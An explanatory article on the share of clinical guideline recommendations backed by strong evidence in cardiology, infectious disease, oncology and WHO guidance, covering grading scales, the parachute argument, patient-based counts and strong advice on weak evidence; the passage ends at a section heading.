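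Surgeons also differ in skill, while a tablet is the same in every hospital. If a trial finds that a new valve repair is no better than the old one, the new repair may really be no better, or the surgeons may still have been learning it. Valderrama and colleagues cite an analysis of 93 randomized trials in heart and chest surgery, which often had too few patients, weak blinding or poor checks on how well the surgeons operated.

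van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge these problems but don't think they excuse leaving operations untested, since surgery has such large effects on patients' lives. They suggest trials that stay closer to ordinary practice, together with better use of patient records. Their own figures give some reason for hope. Minimally invasive procedures are also hard to blind and also depend on the doctor's skill, yet they had more than three times the share at level A that open surgery had.

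For tests, part of the problem is the grading scale. To find out whether a scan detects blocked arteries, researchers give the same patients the scan and a more definitive test and compare the results, which doesn't require randomization. But the ESC's old scale ranked evidence mainly by randomized trials, so even an excellent accuracy study would usually get level B at best.

An accurate test may still do patients no good. *Heart Failure Watchlist Week Ending 6th September 2026* (2026), from the UK patient charity Pumping Marvellous Foundation, describes an AI model that reads routine heart tracings and reportedly picked out up to 81 percent of heart failure cases in data on about 67,000 US patients. This result measures only the model's accuracy. To learn whether patients live longer when doctors use the model, researchers would have to use it for some patients, chosen at random, and not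 for others. Van Dijk and colleagues want guidelines to require randomized trials for claims that a test helps patients, and to accept lower levels of evidence when the advice concerns accuracy alone.

Company money partly explains why advice on drugs reaches level A more often. Valderrama and colleagues note that industry helped fund most of the highest-cited recent randomized trials. But devices have manufacturers too, and only 5.5 percent of the US advice on them is at level A, probably in part because regulators demand randomized trials more consistently for new drugs than for new devices.

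Lifestyle advice had the highest share at level A in the US guidelines, 25.9 percent. The usual explanations fit this group worst, because no company earns much when a patient takes up walking, and nobody can hide from patients whether they are exercising. Perhaps public bodies paid for the trials. A few well-tested pieces of advice may also appear in many guidelines. The 2020 count by Fanaroff and colleagues would include every repetition, which would raise the share without adding evidence.

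### Advice that nobody would randomize

Van Dijk and colleagues found more advice that will probably never be tested in a trial. One European guideline recommended that doctors always explain a patient's diagnosis and prognosis (class I, level C). The guideline on preventing heart disease recommended higher fuel taxes (also class I, level C), and about a third of its recommendations concerned public policy. Other recommendations covered the training of junior doctors and vaginal delivery for healthy women. Van Dijk and colleagues would move the policy advice into separate documents because it doesn't help doctors treat individual patients and is often political.

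They also list this kind of advice among the reasons for the low levels of evidence, but their figures suggest that it matters little. Only 155 recommendations fell outside treatment and diagnosis, and 22 of those (14 percent) were at level A, so leaving them out would not change the overall share at level A. Some policy advice is probably counted under treatment, which includes prevention, but there would have to be a great deal of it to explain why half of the treatment advice is at level C.

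More advice could be tested than one might think. Guideline Central (2026), a website that summarizes guidelines, lists the new recommendations in the ESC's 2026 heart failure guideline. One is that a specialist "shock team" should help choose a temporary heart pump for patients whose circulation is failing. Another is that doctors should raise goals of care and end-of-life plans with patients whose disease is advanced. Neither resembles a drug treatment, but hospitals could set up shock teams in a random order and compare deaths with and without them. Researchers have run similar tests before, since 5 percent of the US recommendations on health services and policy are at level A.

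Doctors owe patients an explanation of their diagnosis whether or not it improves their health. They would still have to give one if a trial found that informed patients lived no longer than uninformed ones, so the recommendation to explain doesn't need a trial. A shock team does need one, because its only purpose is to improve results. When a panel puts both recommendations in class I at level C, the grades don't show this difference.

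### The parachute argument

Doctors sometimes defend untested treatments on the ground that the benefit is too obvious to need a trial. Smith and Pell (2003) made the best-known version of this argument in a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They searched the medical literature for randomized trials of parachutes and found none. They pointed out that people have survived long falls without a parachute, and that people who jump without one probably have more mental illness than people who wear one, so the two groups are not comparable. They concluded that readers could either accept that common sense is sometimes enough or invite the strictest advocates of evidence-based medicine to volunteer for the trial.

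Almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute dies, while about one parachute jump in 100,000 is fatal. No confounder, such as mental health, income or smoking, could produce a gap that size. Randomization is worth doing when a treatment's effect is small enough that other differences between patients could explain it. Smith and Pell give the example of hormone replacement therapy. Women who took it had less heart disease in observational studies, but randomized trials showed that it raised the risk.

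So the argument depends on how many treatments work as well as parachutes, and probably very few do. In 2016, researchers went through 822 articles that cited the joke and found 35 that likened a particular medical practice to a parachute. For 22 of the 35, someone had already started or planned a randomized trial:

| What had happened in the trials | Practices |
|---|---|
| Clear benefit | 6 |
| No benefit, or harm | 5 |
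| Mixed results | 5 |
| Trials halted | 2 |
| Trials still under way | 4 |

Only 6 of the 16 practices with results clearly helped. For the five of those six whose benefit could be calculated, 11 to 31 more patients in every 100 did well with the treatment than without it, so doctors had to treat three to nine people for one to benefit. These effects are big by medical standards but much smaller than a parachute's, since barely more than one person has to use a parachute for one to benefit.

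These results may understate how well doctors spot obvious benefits, because people are most likely to compare a practice to a parachute when somebody has questioned it. Undisputed treatments, such as setting a broken leg, don't need an article to defend them. The 13 practices without any trial included both emergency surgery for bleeding that presses on the brain, which few people would want to randomize, and injecting an anti-inflammatory drug near the spine to treat the aftereffects of a stroke, which researchers could easily test. Even so, calling a practice a parachute was not a reliable sign that it worked.

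Predictions that nobody will ever run a trial can also turn out wrong. The philosopher of science John Worrall listed removing an inflamed appendix among treatments that had never had a randomized trial and presumably never would. Researchers have since run four trials comparing the operation with antibiotics, and it seems some patients can avoid surgery.

A few treatments come close to the parachute standard. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for a genetically distinctive type of rectal cancer. In all of the first 12 patients treated, the tumor disappeared on every conventional test, and none of them had needed the usual surgery, chemotherapy or radiation. Even if half of such patients would have done this well without the drug, which is surely far too generous an assumption, the chance of 12 successes in a row would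 be 1 in 4,096. That makes luck a poor explanation even without a control group, though 12 patients can't show how long the benefit lasts or how common serious side effects are.

Strong belief in a treatment can also spoil a trial that does go ahead. Researchers eventually ran a randomized trial of parachutes, also as a joke. According to *Clinical Animal Behaviour*, they asked 92 people to jump, and 23 agreed. The volunteers jumped from small aircraft parked on the ground (ENTtoday, 2019), so parachutes made no difference to the risk of injury. Similarly, heart surgeons who are sure that an operation saves the sickest patients may offer a trial only to people who would do fairly well without it. A result of "no benefit" is then weak evidence about the patients who need the operation most.

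### The new European grades

The ESC has rewritten its levels of evidence and now grades treatments and tests on separate scales. Jüni, Antoniou and colleagues (2025), in *2024 Revision of the level of evidence grading system*, set out the levels for treatment and prevention. Di Angelantonio, Pennells and colleagues (2025), in *2024 Revision of the level of evidence grading system*, set out those for diagnostic tests and for models that predict a patient's risk.

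| Level | Treatment and prevention | Diagnostic tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | Usually two or more randomized trials that are large enough and free from major bias, with a combined P value below, for example, 0.005 | At least two high-quality studies showing that the test is accurate enough |
| B | B1: usually at least one such trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials, with a P value below, for example, 0.05. B2: at least two large enough nonrandomized studies with careful control of bias, or a meta-analysis of small trials | One high-quality study, or at least two of moderate quality |
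| C | Nonrandomized studies without careful control of bias, a single small trial, or expert consensus | Anything weaker, including expert consensus |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment does nothing. When a treatment does nothing, a P value below 0.05 turns up about one time in 20, and one below 0.005 about one time in 200. The old scale had no P value threshold.

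Level A no longer requires a randomized trial for tests or for prediction models, such as scores that estimate a patient's risk of stroke. A model can reach level A with one high-quality study that builds it and two studies of at least moderate quality that check it on other patients. Di Angelantonio and colleagues thus remove a disadvantage that tests had under the old scale. But level A now has two meanings, because for a drug it means that patients do better, while for a scan it can mean only that the scan is accurate.

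Dividing level B is a clear improvement, because readers will see whether a recommendation rests on a proper trial (B1) or on observational studies (B2). But Jüni and colleagues leave level C undivided, although van Dijk and colleagues had urged wider use of the separate American label for expert opinion.

In a preliminary analysis of 28 European class I, level A recommendations from nine guidelines, at least three quarters passed the new threshold, a P value of 0.005. The researchers pooled the studies that each guideline cited and calculated a z-value, which measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would produce. The threshold corresponds to a z-value of 2.81. The median among the 28 recommendations was 4.82, and the weakest fell short at 2.31 (a P value of about 0.02).

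So most of these recommendations would probably stay at level A if chance were the only concern. The analysis didn't test whether the trials were large enough or free from bias, which the new scale also requires. Thirteen of the 28 recommendations came from a single guideline, on heart disease and diabetes, so the 28 may not be typical.

The same analysis shows that good heart treatments have far smaller effects than parachutes. The median odds ratio was 0.73, a 27 percent cut in the odds of a bad outcome. If 10 in 100 untreated patients would have a heart attack, for example, treatment would reduce that to between 7 and 8. That benefit is worth having when millions of people take the drug, but no doctor could notice it from experience, and confounding could easily imitate or hide it. Much of the best-supported advice in cardiology therefore could not have been established by expert opinion.

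The new scale will make it hard to compare future European counts with the old ones, because grades could change without any new research. A drug recommendation supported by two trials with a combined P value of 0.02 could fall from A to B1, and one supported by a single small trial could fall from B to C. Advice on an accurate scan could rise from B to A.

Van Dijk and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate how large the effect could be. They counted 499 recommendations at level A, including 411 on treatment, and 225 recommendations on tests at level B. If half of those 225 moved up to A, the overall share at level A would rise from 14.1 to 17.3 percent, and cardiology would appear to have started closing the gap. If a quarter of the treatment recommendations at level A also moved down, the share would be back at 14.4 percent, which would hide both changes.

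The old and new scales will also coexist for some years. The new grades are already in use: the Pumping Marvellous Foundation quotes a "Class IIa, level B1" recommendation from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC)'s 2026 guideline on cardiac rehabilitation. But the ESC's *All ESC Practice Guidelines* still lists more than 20 guidelines from before 2026, some of them from 2018 or earlier. Pooling all current guidelines, as earlier counts did, will therefore combine grades that mean different things. A fair comparison would require regrading a sample of the old recommendations on the new scale and reporting treatments and tests separately.

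## Infection, cancer and other specialties, and other ways of counting

Cardiology is fairly typical of medicine. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations in US Medical Society Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) sampled 309 guidelines that 23 US medical societies published between 2019 and 2023, in fields from dermatology to emergency medicine. Only 768 of the 7,582 recommendations (10 percent) rested on strong evidence. Another 22 percent had moderate evidence and 32 percent had weak or very weak evidence. The remaining 36 percent had no rating, in some cases because the panel relied on consensus.

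The American College of Cardiology supplied 1,076 of these recommendations, more than any other society. If 8.5 percent of them had strong evidence, as in the 2019 count of US heart guidelines, the share for the other 22 societies would still be about 10 percent. Leaving out the unrated recommendations makes a bigger difference, raising the overall share with strong evidence from 10 to 16 percent.

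The sample leaves out two large guideline publishers, the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). Researchers have counted the grades in both organizations' guidelines more than once.

### Infection

IDSA has long used a scale that combines a letter from A to E for the strength of the recommendation with a Roman numeral for the level of evidence, as Khan, Khan and colleagues (2010) explain in *Quality and Strength of Evidence of the Infectious Diseases Society of America*. *SEOM–GEICAM–SOLTI clinical guidelines in advanced breast cancer (2022)*, a Spanish guideline that borrowed the scale, defines the evidence levels. Level I means at least one properly randomized trial. Level II covers non-randomized trials, observational studies and dramatic results from uncontrolled experiments. Level III means the opinions of respected authorities,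 clinical experience or descriptive studies.

In 41 IDSA guidelines from January 1994 to May 2010, 14 percent of the 4,218 recommendations were at level I, 31 percent at level II and 55 percent at level III. These percentages are similar to cardiology's, but IDSA's top level is easier to reach because it requires only one good trial. By the rough estimate from the 2019 count, about 22 percent of US heart recommendations had at least one reasonably good trial behind them, so infection guidelines had weaker support by that measure.

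Ten years later, the proportions had hardly changed. *An analysis of research quality underlying IDSA clinical practice guidelines* (Greiner, Essex and Wheeler, 2021) counted 2,920 recommendations in 29 guidelines from 2012 to 2019. Of these, 14 percent were at the top level, 32 percent in the middle and 54 percent at the bottom. The near-perfect match with the earlier figures may be partly due to chance, since IDSA had by then moved many of its guidelines to GRADE and the levels no longer meant quite the same thing.

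Greiner and colleagues also compared three guidelines with their earlier versions and found no significant change in any of them. The comparisons covered only 85 to 195 recommendations each, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. But an earlier comparison of five updated IDSA guidelines also suggests little improvement. The new versions had many more recommendations, and most of the additions were at levels II and III.

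Some infections are very hard to study. *Diagnosis and treatment of invasive pulmonary aspergillosis in critically ill intensive care patients* (Wichmann, Hoenigl and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a German guideline on a mold infection of the lungs. Autopsy studies suggest that doctors recognize only about 40 percent of cases in intensive care before the patient dies, so researchers would struggle to find eligible patients for a trial. Trials were so scarce that the panel classed all its recommendations as expert opinion, including its first choice of drugs, although it cites a landmark 2002 study for one of them, voriconazole.

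### Cancer and category 2A

NCCN is an alliance of leading US cancer centers. Its guidelines set the usual standard of cancer care in the United States, and insurers use them to decide what to pay for. Chengappa, Desai and colleagues, in *Level of Scientific Evidence Underlying the National Comprehensive Cancer Network Clinical Practice Guidelines*, explain its categories, which combine the evidence with the result of a panel vote:

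| Category | Evidence | Panel vote in favor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level, such as randomized trials | At least 85% |
| 2A | Lower-level | At least 85% |
| 2B | Lower-level | 50% to just under 85% |
| 3 | Any level, with major disagreement | At least 25% |

Poonacha and Go (2011) made the first count, in *Level of scientific evidence underlying recommendations arising from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network*, which covered the ten most common cancers. Of 1,023 recommendations, 6 percent were in category 1, 83 percent in 2A, 10 percent in 2B and 1 percent in category 3. Desai, Go and Poonacha (2021) repeated the count with the 2019 editions in *Category of evidence and consensus underlying National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines*, and found shares of 7, 87, 6 and 0 percent, respectively.

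The share of recommendations in category 1 rose by only one percentage point, but their number roughly doubled, from about 60 to about 130, as the guidelines grew to 1,818 recommendations. Growth in the total number of recommendations therefore seems to explain the nearly flat share here, although it can't explain the flat share in cardiology after 2008.

The shares vary widely around these averages, as they do in heart guidelines. In both years, 30 percent of the treatment advice on breast cancer was in category 1, while the share for kidney cancer fell from 28 to 10 percent. There was no category 1 advice on screening or on follow-up after treatment in either count. Blood cancers had even less support, with Chengappa and colleagues finding 3 percent of recommendations in category 1 in 2011 and 5 percent in 2020.

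Most NCCN advice is in category 2A, and readers can learn little about the evidence from that label. A recommendation with no printed category is 2A by default. Chengappa and colleagues point out that NCCN doesn't distinguish weak evidence from no evidence. Categories 2A and 2B differ only in the panel's vote. On a panel of 30, a treatment with lower-level evidence gets 2A if 26 members vote for it and 2B if 25 do, so one member's change of mind can raise the category without any new study.

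A "2A" rating mainly means that the specialists agree, but a doctor who sees it just below "1" may well take it to mean good evidence that falls a little short of the best. The specialists' agreement is worth knowing about, but they could agree because several decent studies had similar results or because they were all trained to do the same thing.

Scores that NCCN introduced in 2015 show that category 2A includes recommendations with good evidence as well as weak. Its panels score drug treatments from 1 to 5 on the quality and consistency of the evidence, among other things. For quality, a 4 means several well-designed randomized trials. In 29 guidelines current at the end of 2016, the panels gave 500 of 1,782 recommendations at least a 4 on both scores. Only 112 of those 500 were in category 1. About 376 were in 2A, along with some 1,200 recommendations that had weaker evidence.

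For one kind of ovarian cancer that no longer responds to platinum drugs, NCCN listed 31 treatments, all in category 2A. The panel scored the evidence as strong for only two of them.

NCCN rejects the charge that it fails to support its advice. Its chief executive, Robert Carlson, replied to critics that the guidelines contain more than 24,500 references and that most recommendations on drug treatment carry the extra scores, according to MDedge. This is a reasonable defense of the drug advice, at least for doctors who have time to look up the scores. It doesn't defend the advice on surgery, staging or follow-up, which the scores don't cover.

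Other societies give more detail on the same questions. *Sentinel lymph node mapping in endometrial cancer* compares guidelines on a way to check whether cancer of the womb has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Every NCCN recommendation was in category 2A. The European society's seven recommendations were spread over three levels: two rested on small or flawed randomized trials, two on studies that followed patients forward in time, and three on studies that looked back at past patients.

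Even in category 1, 31 of the 143 drug recommendations had weaker evidence by the panels' own scores. A trial can also make a new drug look better than it is by comparing it with something worse than the best existing treatment. *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* found no significant difference in how often drugs reached category 1 between trials with appropriate and inappropriate comparisons, though drugs tested with no comparison group got lower categories.

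### Specialties at the high and low ends

European cancer guidelines have one of the highest shares of recommendations backed by top-level evidence. *Levels of evidence and grades of recommendation supporting European society for medical oncology* (Skelin, Perkov-Stipičin and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,823 recommendations in 41 current guidelines of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) and found 550, or 30 percent, at level I. The share was 42 percent for drugs, 16 percent for surgery and 10 percent for follow-up, much the same ranking as in cardiology.

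Much of the gap between NCCN's 7 percent and ESMO's 30 percent seems to come from the labels. American and European oncologists can read the same trials, but ESMO gives level I for a single large, good trial, and Skelin and colleagues warn that NCCN's category 1 is much stricter. They also took the more favorable level whenever a recommendation had two. NCCN's extra scores allow a better, though still rough, comparison. By those scores, 28 percent of its drug recommendations had several good, consistent trials behind them, while 42 percent of ESMO's had at least one.

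Guidelines on digestive and liver disease are closer to the average. Saito, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting Recommendations in Gastroenterology*, collected 3,609 statements from US societies. Panels had rated 2,609 of these with GRADE, and 327 of the rated statements (13 percent) had high-level evidence. About 900 others had no rating, and counting them as lacking high-level evidence lowers the share to about 9 percent. They also found that the share with high-level evidence had declined over time while the number of statements published each year grew.

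The lowest share of recommendations with high-quality evidence comes from advice on treating infection in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quality of guidelines for infection management in sepsis* extracted 128 recommendations from 11 guidelines and put them all on the GRADE scale. None had high-quality evidence, 12 percent had moderate, 28 percent low and 60 percent very low. Most were weak recommendations, so the panels were at least appropriately cautious.

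| Guidelines | Recommendations | Top grade | Share at top | Bottom grade | Share at bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, US and Europe, 2013–2024 | 10,923 | Several randomized trials | 14% | Weak studies or expert opinion | 46% |
| Infection, IDSA, 1994–2010 | 4,218 | At least one randomized trial | 14% | Expert opinion or descriptive studies | 55% |
| Infection, IDSA, 2012–2019 | 2,920 | High-quality research | 14% | Low-quality research or expert opinion | 54% |
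| Ten common cancers, NCCN, 2019 | 1,818 | High-level evidence and 85% agreement | 7% | Major disagreement | 0% |
| Cancer, ESMO, current in 2022 | 1,823 | At least one large, good randomized trial | 30% | No randomized trial (lowest three levels) | 49% |
| Digestive and liver disease, US, 2009–2023 | 2,609 | High certainty (GRADE) | 13% | Very low certainty | 24% |
| Infection in sepsis | 128 | High certainty (GRADE) | 0% | Very low certainty | 60% |
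| 23 US societies, 2019–2023 | 7,582 | "Strong" on various scales | 10% | No rating | 36% |

The rows can be compared only loosely. Suppose a drug did well in one large, well-run randomized trial that nobody has repeated. ESMO would rate advice to use it level I, and so would IDSA on its old scale. The American heart societies would probably rate it B-R, a step below the top. A panel using GRADE might rate the evidence high or moderate. NCCN could choose category 1 or 2A, depending on how its panel judged a single trial and how the members voted. The same research would therefore raise the share of recommendations in the top category in some rows and leave it unchanged in others.

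The bottom grades differ even more. NCCN's 0 percent means only that the panels rarely had a major disagreement, even though it looks like the best result in the table.

Despite these differences, top grades are a minority in every row, and they exceed 14 percent only in ESMO's. Heart guidelines are no worse than the rest and may be somewhat better, given how strict the criteria for their top grade are.

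### Counting patients instead of recommendations

All these counts give common and rare advice equal weight. In 1995, Ellis and colleagues counted patients instead in *Inpatient general medicine is evidence based*. They identified the main diagnosis and main treatment of 109 patients on a hospital's general medical ward, then looked for evidence that each treatment worked. Randomized trials supported the treatment for 53 percent of the patients, and the team agreed that there was convincing evidence of other kinds for another 29 percent, bringing the total to 82 percent.

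The result surprised people because, as *Evidence based general practice* recounts, many had believed that less than 20 percent of medical practice had a scientific basis. The same method gave 81 percent in a single British general practice, and an audit of 100 surgical patients at a teaching hospital gave 95 percent. Sackett (1996), a leading advocate of evidence-based medicine, cited such audits to rebut the charge that it could be practiced only in ivory towers.

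These figures depend heavily on what the researchers accepted as convincing. The surgical audit, for instance, counted a treatment as supported if other evidence was strong enough to make a placebo-controlled trial unethical. That is close to the parachute argument, which doctors have often been too quick to use.

*Randomized controlled trials and consensus as a basis for interventions in internal medicine*, a Swedish study, separated trials from opinion more clearly. It covered 197 consecutive patients admitted to a teaching hospital, who had 369 combinations of diagnosis and treatment. Randomized trials supported 186 of these (50 percent). For treatments without trials, the researchers asked national panels of experienced clinicians, who agreed on another 125 (34 percent). Counting consensus as evidence would therefore raise the supported share from 50 to 84 percent.

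Trials supported 64 percent of the treatments given to the Swedish patients with heart disease. A much smaller share of heart recommendations is at level A, partly because the researchers didn't require several trials, and probably also because doctors use the well-tested treatments most often.

The audits have other weaknesses: each covers only one hospital or practice, and most are from the 1990s. Those that count only a patient's main treatment leave out the scans, dose changes and follow-up visits that go with it, and guidelines have the least evidence for these. A trial may also support a drug in general without having included anyone similar to the patient being treated, such as an 85-year-old.

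### Treatments in Cochrane reviews

A third approach counts each treatment once, however many patients receive it. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews*, sampled reviews from Cochrane, an organization that gathers and assesses the studies on medical questions. They randomly selected 2,428 reviews, about a third of those published between January 2008 and March 2021, and ended up with 1,567 treatments. Only 5.6 percent, or about 88, had high-quality evidence of a statistically significant benefit on the first main outcome listed in the review.

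The other 94 percent includes both treatments that good trials found to have no benefit and treatments that may work well but have only small or flawed trials behind them, so the figure isn't proof that none of them work. Cochrane's reviewers also have more reason to examine a disputed treatment than one that everybody accepts, so the sample probably contains few of the most obviously useful treatments.

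The figures on harm are at least as worrying. Howick and colleagues found that the reviews measured harms for only 577 of the treatments (37 percent). Of these, 127 had statistically significant evidence of harm, which is 8 percent of all the treatments but 22 percent of those whose harms were measured. An audit of patients' treatments that covers only evidence of benefit would miss this problem.

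### How a tenth of the advice can cover most patients

The results of counting recommendations and counting patients are easier to reconcile with an invented example. Suppose a guideline has 100 recommendations, each for a different main treatment, and a hospital treats 1,000 patients according to it:

| Level | Recommendations | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 700 |
| B | 40 | 200 |
| C | 50 | 100 |
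| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Only 10 percent of the recommendations are at level A, but 70 percent of the patients get a level A treatment. Each level A recommendation applies to 70 patients on average, and each level C recommendation to 2. A pattern like this is plausible because a common disease gives researchers plenty of patients for a trial and companies a large market. Hospital prescribing is also repetitive. In *The practice of evidence-based medicine in an acute medical ward*, Hui, Mak and colleagues studied 129 patients on a Hong Kong ward, where doctors prescribed 91 different drug treatments on 312 occasions.

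Now suppose that each patient also needs four smaller decisions, such as which scan to order or when to stop a drug, and that level A evidence supports the advice on 10 percent of these. The 1,000 patients then involve 5,000 decisions, of which 1,100 have level A evidence (700 main treatments and 400 smaller decisions). The share falls from 70 to 22 percent, although the patients and their main treatments are the same, because the count now includes the rest of their care.

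Which count to use depends on the question. For a doctor looking up an unfamiliar problem, the share of recommendations is the most relevant figure, since it roughly indicates how likely the advice is to have good trials behind it. Researchers can also use it to see how many questions still need studies. But it is a poor guide to how much of everyday care has good evidence, and people who quote "10 percent" as the share of medicine that rests on science are misusing it in this way. Counts like that of Ellis and colleagues are a better guide to everyday care, at least for main treatments, provided that they report trials separately from other evidence. The Cochrane figure measures only how often the treatments that reviewers chose to examine had high-quality evidence of benefit.

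## Strong advice on weak evidence at the WHO and in heart and cancer guidelines

Guideline panels at the World Health Organization (WHO) and in US heart and cancer medicine have often told doctors to use a treatment that lacked good trials, when they could have written only that it may be worth trying.

Under GRADE, a strong recommendation should suit all or almost all patients, so a doctor can follow it without going through the evidence each time. With a weak recommendation, which many panels call "conditional", the doctor usually needs to look at the evidence and decide with the patient, according to *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines*. Suppose a drug may prolong life a little and certainly causes nausea. Some patients would want it and others wouldn't, but if the recommendation is strong, a busy doctor will probably prescribe it to both.

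*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) tells panels to make conditional recommendations when the certainty of the evidence is low, except in special circumstances. Researchers call a strong recommendation based on low or very low certainty evidence "discordant".

### How often WHO panels advise firmly

Health ministries, especially in poorer countries, use WHO guidelines to set policy. In 2007, after critics complained that its panels made too little use of systematic reviews, WHO set up a committee to check its guidelines, and GRADE came into wider use there. Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014), in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, examined 43 guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that graded both the evidence and the advice. Of the 456 recommendations in these guidelines, 289 (63 percent) were strong, and 160 of the strong ones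 (55 percent) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty.

| Certainty of evidence | Recommendations | Strong | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 54 | 50 | 93% |
| Moderate | 100 | 79 | 79% |
| Low | 158 | 95 | 60% |
| Very low | 144 | 65 | 45% |
| Total | 456 | 289 | 63% |

The panels were less likely to make strong recommendations when the evidence was worse, but readers still could not infer much about the evidence from the word "strong". About 34 percent of all recommendations were based on evidence of high or moderate certainty, compared with 45 percent of strong ones.

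Maternal health, child health, HIV and tuberculosis accounted for 133 of the 160 discordant recommendations. All 11 strong recommendations on pandemic influenza were discordant.

Later figures are no better. Alexander's doctoral thesis, *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (2015), added 11 guidelines that WHO released in 2013. Of their 94 recommendations, 64 were strong, and 52 of those (81 percent) were discordant. The sample is small, and a few unusual topics could have raised the share. *The Use of GRADE Methods to Support the Recommendations for Health interventions*, by Chen, Chen and Yang, covers WHO guidelines up to October 2019, by which time 164 of 218 involved GRADE. This interim report still describes discordant recommendations as very frequent, though it gives no percentages. The early figures therefore seem unlikely to reflect only panels getting used to a new system.

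### When weak evidence justifies firm advice

Some discordant recommendations are perfectly sensible. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, set out GRADE's approach to deciding how strong a recommendation should be, and GRADE's developers recognize five situations in which a panel may advise firmly on weak evidence. These are the situations, with examples that other researchers have used to illustrate them:

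| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The condition threatens the patient's life and the treatment might help | A fungal infection, blastomycosis, has spread through the body. The drug amphotericin is more toxic than the alternative but may save more lives | Give amphotericin |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | For cataract surgery, injecting anesthetic behind the eye may have some advantages over numbing the surface, but it can cause bleeding and even life-threatening complications | Numb the surface instead |
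| Two treatments seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Against a stomach lymphoma linked to bacteria, antibiotics seem to work as well as radiation or stomach surgery | Use antibiotics |
| Two options have similar benefits, with good evidence, and one may be riskier | People with a very mild thyroid deficiency feel no better on thyroid hormones than without them, and the hormones may do harm | Don't prescribe the hormones |
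| The benefit is modest or uncertain, and the harm could be catastrophic | Testosterone strengthens bone and muscle in men who lack it, but might make prostate cancer spread | Don't give it to men with prostate cancer |

In each case the panel is unsure about something that doesn't change the decision. Nobody knows how many lives amphotericin saves in blastomycosis, but a patient who may well die without it will almost certainly accept the side effects. The evidence that testosterone makes cancer spread is poor, but a man with prostate cancer who took it would be risking his life for stronger muscles, and few well-informed men would do that.

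Three of the five situations lead to advice against a treatment. The other two are emergencies and choices between treatments where one is clearly safer or cheaper. So if a panel often tells doctors to do something on weak evidence, most of that advice should concern patients whose lives are in danger, or safer or cheaper alternatives to existing treatments.

Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, studied eight Irish national guidelines, half of them on emergencies such as sepsis and severe bleeding during surgery. They found 78 strong recommendations based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Either 55 or 57 of these (the paper gives both numbers) fitted one of the five situations, most often the life-threatening one. The rest were mostly about local procedure, such as which organization should be responsible for a task. None of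 the panels had said which situation it was relying on, so Chong and colleagues had to work that out themselves.

WHO's recommendations did much worse on the same test. Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, went back to the 160 discordant recommendations and sorted them:

| Reviewers' judgment | Recommendations |
|---|---|
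| Fitted one of the five situations | 25 (16%) |
| The evidence was better than the panel had said | 33 (21%) |
| Good practice that needed no grade | 29 (18%) |
| Should have been conditional | 73 (46%) |

The 33 recommendations with underrated evidence include some where the panel overlooked indirect evidence. One panel advised that children with HIV who live with someone who has tuberculosis should get a preventive drug, isoniazid. It rated the evidence very low because there were no directly applicable trials in children. The reviewers thought that trials in adults justified a moderate rating, and a member of the panel later agreed. An example of good practice is the advice that health services should have both paracetamol and ibuprofen available for treating pain. This advice has plenty of indirect support and does not need a formal review.

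That leaves 73 of the 456 recommendations, or 16 percent, that were firmer than they should have been. This is a fairer measure of the problem than the 55 percent people usually quote, though it is still a lot of advice for governments to act on. It also depends on accepting GRADE's rules, which several of the reviewers had helped to write. A panel that disagreed with those rules would count as mistaken however good its reasons were. But WHO had chosen to use GRADE, so it seems fair to hold its panels to it.

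### Heart and cancer guidelines

The best data on US guidelines come from Yao and colleagues, whose study of 12 heart guidelines produced the estimate that 14 percent of recommendations are expert opinion. They also tested whether panels advise more firmly when they call their advice consensus-based than when they call it evidence-based. For this test they added 69 guidelines from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which contain 1,094 recommendations. ASCO panels label each recommendation as either consensus-based or evidence-based. In the heart guidelines, Yao and colleagues counted advice labeled expert opinion as consensus-based and everything else as evidence-based.

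These are the results for recommendations with low-quality evidence:

| | Recommendations | Strong | Strong and fitting none of the five situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA, consensus-based | 200 | 115 (58%) | 111 (56%) |
| ACC/AHA, evidence-based | 304 | 117 (38%) | 95 (31%) |
| ASCO, consensus-based | 292 | 92 (32%) | 72 (25%) |
| ASCO, evidence-based | 112 | 30 (27%) | 10 (9%) |

In the heart guidelines, panels gave strong advice 38 percent of the time when they had some weak studies and 58 percent of the time when they had only expert opinion. One would expect the reverse. Weak studies may make panels more cautious, because even a poor study can show that a treatment's effect is small or that some patients did badly. A less worrying explanation is that much of the advice based on expert opinion is standard good practice, like estimating a patient's risks before valve surgery. The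 data can't show which explanation is right.

The difference is much less clear in the cancer guidelines. The odds of a strong recommendation were 92 to 200 for consensus-based advice and 30 to 82 for evidence-based advice, or about 1.3 times higher with consensus. Yao and colleagues report 2.9 times (plausible range 1.1 to 7.8) because their statistical model accounts for which guideline each recommendation came from. For the heart guidelines, the simple calculation gives 2.2 and the model gives 2.1, so that result doesn't depend on the method.

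### How far to trust the verdicts

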